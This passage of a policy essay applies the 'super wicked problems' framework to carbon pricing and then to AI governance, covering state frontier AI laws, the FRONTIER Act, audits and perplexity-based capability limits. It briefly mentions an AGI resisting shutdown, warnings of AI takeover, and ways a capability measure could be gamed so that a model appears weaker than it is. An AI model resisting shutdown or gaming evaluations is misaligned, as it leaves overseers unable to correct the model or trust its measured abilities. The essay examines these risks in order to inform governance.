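The other policy, California's cap-and-trade programme, has lasted. It limits total emissions from the industries it covers, and companies buy and trade permits to emit. Levin and colleagues thought the state's air regulator had made the programme more legitimate by planning in advance how to correct unintended harm. In September 2025 the legislature extended the programme to 2045 and renamed it cap-and-invest.

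The market has since become looser. Lost Coast Outpost's *California’s Carbon Market Changed This Year* (2026) describes a May 2026 agreement that created a pool of free permits, worth as much as $4 billion, for polluters that pledge to invest in cutting emissions. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office expects the agreement to roughly halve yearly auction revenue, although the regulator denies that the new incentives will affect revenue. Permits have sold at the minimum price in recent auctions. One environmental consultant said the changes guarantee that California will miss its 2030 target, while the economist Meredith Fowlie said the market was still providing a price signal and raising money.

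Some of that money has created defenders. *In standoff with Newsom, California Democrats claw back $450 million* (Yu, 2026) reports that when the new rules threatened funding for climate programmes, legislators won back $450 million, including money for transit and water projects. We would expect this kind of support under the framework. But the legislators won funding rather than a tighter limit on emissions, so support for what a programme pays for can survive while the programme does less for the climate.

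California already shares its carbon market with Quebec and plans to link it with Washington State's. Officials expect the link to raise permit prices in California. It could also lower them in Washington, which has a stricter programme, and reduce the state's permit revenue. Expanding the market could therefore strengthen support for the policy in California but weaken it in Washington.

California's programme has done better than British Columbia's consumer tax on durability and expansion. It does less well on the fourth question, because a market that survives by handing out more free permits may no longer serve its aim. The two cases differ in too many ways to show why one lasted. For instance, California charges companies rather than adding a visible tax at the pump, and its political system makes repeal harder.

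### The Inflation Reduction Act

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tests the same logic, though it was not one of Levin and colleagues' cases. It offered tax credits for clean energy, electric cars and factories, and many supporters expected the resulting investment to create defenders in both parties. A group of House Republicans publicly opposed full repeal, but Congress cut many of the credits in July 2025.

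The new law ended the tax credits for electric car purchases after September 2025 and for home energy improvements after December 2025. It also gave wind and solar developers short deadlines to start or finish their projects. It kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture, along with most of the support for manufacturing, but added new limits on foreign suppliers. It extended the credit for clean fuels.

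Those Republicans may have helped prevent full repeal. But defending a credit in principle is easier than voting against one's party on a bill that also contains tax cuts one wants. The Act also had little lock-in. Democrats had passed it without Republican votes under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut it.

As in British Columbia, households lost their part of the policy while much of industry's part remained, although the American policy paid companies and the Canadian one charged them. Investment alone cannot explain which credits survived, because wind and solar companies had also invested heavily. The credits also had less than three years to build support, and many of the factories they were meant to attract had not yet opened.

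## Applying the framework to AI governance

Researchers began applying the super wicked framework to AI well before today's models existed. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) sorts AI policy problems into three classes. The top class contains a single problem, how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this paper means AI with general abilities that can also improve itself. The second class contains problems caused by narrower systems, such as mass job losses and the military use of AI. Gruetzemacher considered the problems in both classes super wicked. The lowest class contains ordinary wicked problems, such as making algorithms accountable.

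The paper applied the four features to three of the problems.

| Feature | AGI | Job automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most surveyed experts expected AGI within 100 years | 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk over two decades | The US military already used autonomous drones |
| No central authority | No intergovernmental body pursued safe AGI | None dealt with mass job losses | None focused on military AI, though UN talks had begun |
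| Causers as solvers | Buyers of AI products help pay for further development | A country that restricts automation hurts its own economy | States want to perfect the technology before accepting limits |
| Irrational discounting | People are unlikely to delay a better life for long-term benefits | Consumers and politicians favour short-term gains | Governments put strategic advantage first |

Some of these entries are weak. A forecast that AGI will arrive within a century is hardly a deadline, and a government that seeks a lasting military advantage may be selfish without discounting the future.

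Gruetzemacher also argued that the problems make each other worse. For example, mass unemployment could bring a populist government to power, which might then abandon an agreement on AI safety.

Gruetzemacher warned against taking the comparison with climate change too far, arguing that cooperation on the climate benefits everyone while cooperation on AI does not. The claim about the climate is too strong, since oil exporters can lose from cooperation. The claim about AI is more persuasive, because a company or state may expect a large reward for getting ahead. But if a race could end with nobody in control of the technology, all the racers would gain from slowing down. Their incentives therefore depend on how likely they think that outcome is.

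### Whether AI problems are wicked at all

In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) instead applied Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts disagree about what general intelligence is, so the problem has no definitive formulation. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models but leaves out AGI. Doker calls this omission a one-off decision with lasting effects, because other governments may copy the Act and academics may neglect a subject that the law ignores. Doker recommends rules that governments keep revising, and urges governments to start before AGI exists, while they still have time to gain experience.

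Doker writes that nobody had yet applied wicked problem theory to AGI, but Gruetzemacher had already done so. Doker's article also sometimes treats a property of planning as a property of the technology. Rittel and Webber's "no stopping rule" means that planners cannot tell when they have solved a problem. Doker applies it to AGI's development, which may have no natural end, and to the possibility that an AGI would resist being shut down. An AGI that resisted shutdown would be dangerous, but engineers might still have a clear test of whether it shuts down.

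Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, arguing that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of their ten problems are not wicked. They separated facts from values. Researchers can test whether a new technique overcomes a known limitation of AI, much as engineers can test a sewer system. But Leech and colleagues conceded that problems involving values, including alignment (getting AI systems to pursue human goals), geopolitics and governance, are better candidates for wickedness. For example, a technology that helps voters control their government counts as progress only for people who want democracy.

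That concession applies to most of AI governance. Defining a problem precisely also doesn't provide more time or a central authority. A company could have an excellent test for a dangerous behaviour and still release a model before running the test.

### The four features in late 2026

Gruetzemacher's evidence is now eight years old. Events in late 2026 allow a new test of each feature, though the conclusions extend Levin and colleagues' framework and are not their findings.

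At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). If he is right, governments have very little time. But Doker notes that predictions of when AGI will arrive range from a few years to centuries. AI researchers have no agreed measure, comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, for estimating how long governments have left.

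Some steps in AI development are already hard to undo, and they are firmer evidence than forecasts that delay can remove options. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them, and no government can later recall every copy. A government that wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading this way has to act before the release. However, such cases don't establish a common deadline.

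The evidence on central authority is also mixed. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

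However, governments can have strong authority over AI even where their rules are weak. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could regulate most frontier development. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Congress has the power to pass such a law, as it had the power to reform health care, but no authority has power over both the United States and China.

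Some AI developers both cause the problem and seek to solve it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had advised employees who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). Employees can follow this advice, whereas a climate campaigner cannot simply stop emitting. But if everyone who prioritized safety left, the companies might have fewer people who would object to a risky release.

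The main difference from climate change is that a few identifiable firms build frontier models, while almost everyone emits greenhouse gases. Customers help pay for AI development, as Gruetzemacher points out, but a government can restrict a handful of developers without first changing how millions of people live. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties, for example, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Climate policy could also target a few companies, such as by taxing oil producers, but drivers would notice the higher price of petrol. Concentration also has a political disadvantage, because a few rich firms can organise against a law more easily than millions of households can.

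Irrational discounting is again the hardest feature to show, because governments have accepted no goal for AI as definite as the 2°C limit on warming. Expert disagreement adds to the difficulty. Suppose a delay in AI development would reduce the benefits to society by 2 units, and a catastrophe would reduce them by 100. Two people who care equally about the future could still disagree about the delay. One who thinks it would lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points would expect it to prevent a loss of 10 units and would support it, while one who thinks it would lower the probability by one point would expect it to prevent a loss of only 1 unit and would oppose it.

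Broken promises would be better evidence that AI governance follows the climate pattern, in which governments put off action they had promised when it comes due. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, postponed its start, and replaced it in May 2026 before the main requirements took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This fits the pattern, but the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the law, so legislators may have wanted to avoid losing in court.

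Complicity is the only feature of super wicked problems that clearly fits AI governance, so calling AI governance super wicked without qualification risks stretching the concept. The diagnostic questions can still help, because any policy meant to control AI over many years has to last, spread and keep serving its aim.

### Whether the state laws can last

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will be the first state law to require annual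 independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Levin and colleagues wrote their questions for climate policy, so applying them to these laws extends them beyond their original purpose.

The laws have little lock-in because they are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal. A more immediate threat is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat conflicting state laws as "impliedly preempted". EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

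MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* concludes that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws. But the administration can still discourage states from passing them. MultiState reports that the administration's funding threat led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing the laws it considered onerous.

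The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

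Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law would still have to survive a presidential veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

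For now, the best protection for state AI laws is that Congress struggles to pass any AI law. The laws' supporters did not design this protection, and it would disappear if both parties agreed on a weak national standard. A federal floor would be more secure, because it would still apply in a state that repealed its own law. But it would protect people only as long as the federal government kept it. British Columbia repealed its consumer carbon tax within weeks of losing a federal floor.

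### Who would defend them

Audits could create a group with a direct interest in the Illinois law. Audit firms would hire staff whose jobs depended on its audit requirement, much as insurance administrators' jobs came to depend on private health plans. But a federal audit requirement would probably serve these firms just as well, so they might defend audits without defending the state laws.

Developers have reasons both to support and to oppose state AI laws. A company that has written a safety framework for California can reuse much of it in New York, and may want its competitors to bear the same costs. But if many states pass different laws, the same company may prefer a single federal rule, so the spread of state laws could increase support for overriding them.

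Safety campaigners are more dependable defenders, but they have less money. When an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws, a safety group objected that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Wider public support is harder to judge. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres influenced their vote, but a voter angry about a local data centre may have no opinion on incident reports. People who do worry about advanced AI may also prefer federal action. Arnold and Amdur argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations.

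Frontier AI laws have already spread much like progressive incrementalism. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes similar elements in the earlier federal draft, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification. But a fourth state with a frontier AI law would mostly regulate the same companies again, whereas a state that joins a carbon market brings in new emitters. Expansion to other countries, especially China, would add more.

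### What auditors would check

An audit can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework reduces the risk enough. If Illinois's auditors check only compliance, a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a form of cost-benefit test, which Auld and colleagues consider a bad fit for super wicked problems. One verifier might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten thousand, and a developer would have a reason to hire the second. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated some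 of this, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal has a similar measurement problem. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text.

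A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. If it assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words in a passage, its perplexity on that passage is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if three successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model's average uncertainty is then the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

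The measure has the advantage of giving one number without requiring anyone to choose a list of tasks. But on 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, but published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the idea.

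Suppose two models have a perplexity of 4, and a developer then uses reinforcement learning to make one better at breaking into computer systems. That model becomes more dangerous, but its perplexity might stay the same or rise. A company could also make a model worse at predicting the test passages without removing any dangerous skill. Kaplan works for a company that the limit would restrict, but these difficulties would exist whoever pointed them out.

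If companies adopted a permanent limit based on perplexity, they would plan their research around it, and those that did well under it would resist changing it. It would be safer to lock in the goal that no developer builds a model more capable than its safeguards can handle, and leave the measure and thresholds adjustable. A thermostatic institution would then tighten the threshold or replace the measure if a model within the limit showed a dangerous ability in other tests.

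The FRONTIER Act would allow some adjustment. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an official could raise that threshold by rule. Trahan's office describes no power to lower it, which officials would need if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, and officials could renew a final order only with a new finding of risk. These time limits would protect companies from indefinite suspension on weak evidence, but they would let a restriction lapse if officials failed to act.

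Because their preferences are time-inconsistent, companies would be tempted to loosen adjustable limits just as the limits began to restrict development. One safeguard would be to make limits harder to loosen than to tighten, perhaps by requiring published evidence and a waiting period before loosening them. OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies, so the companies whose products a limit restricts would also decide whether to loosen it.
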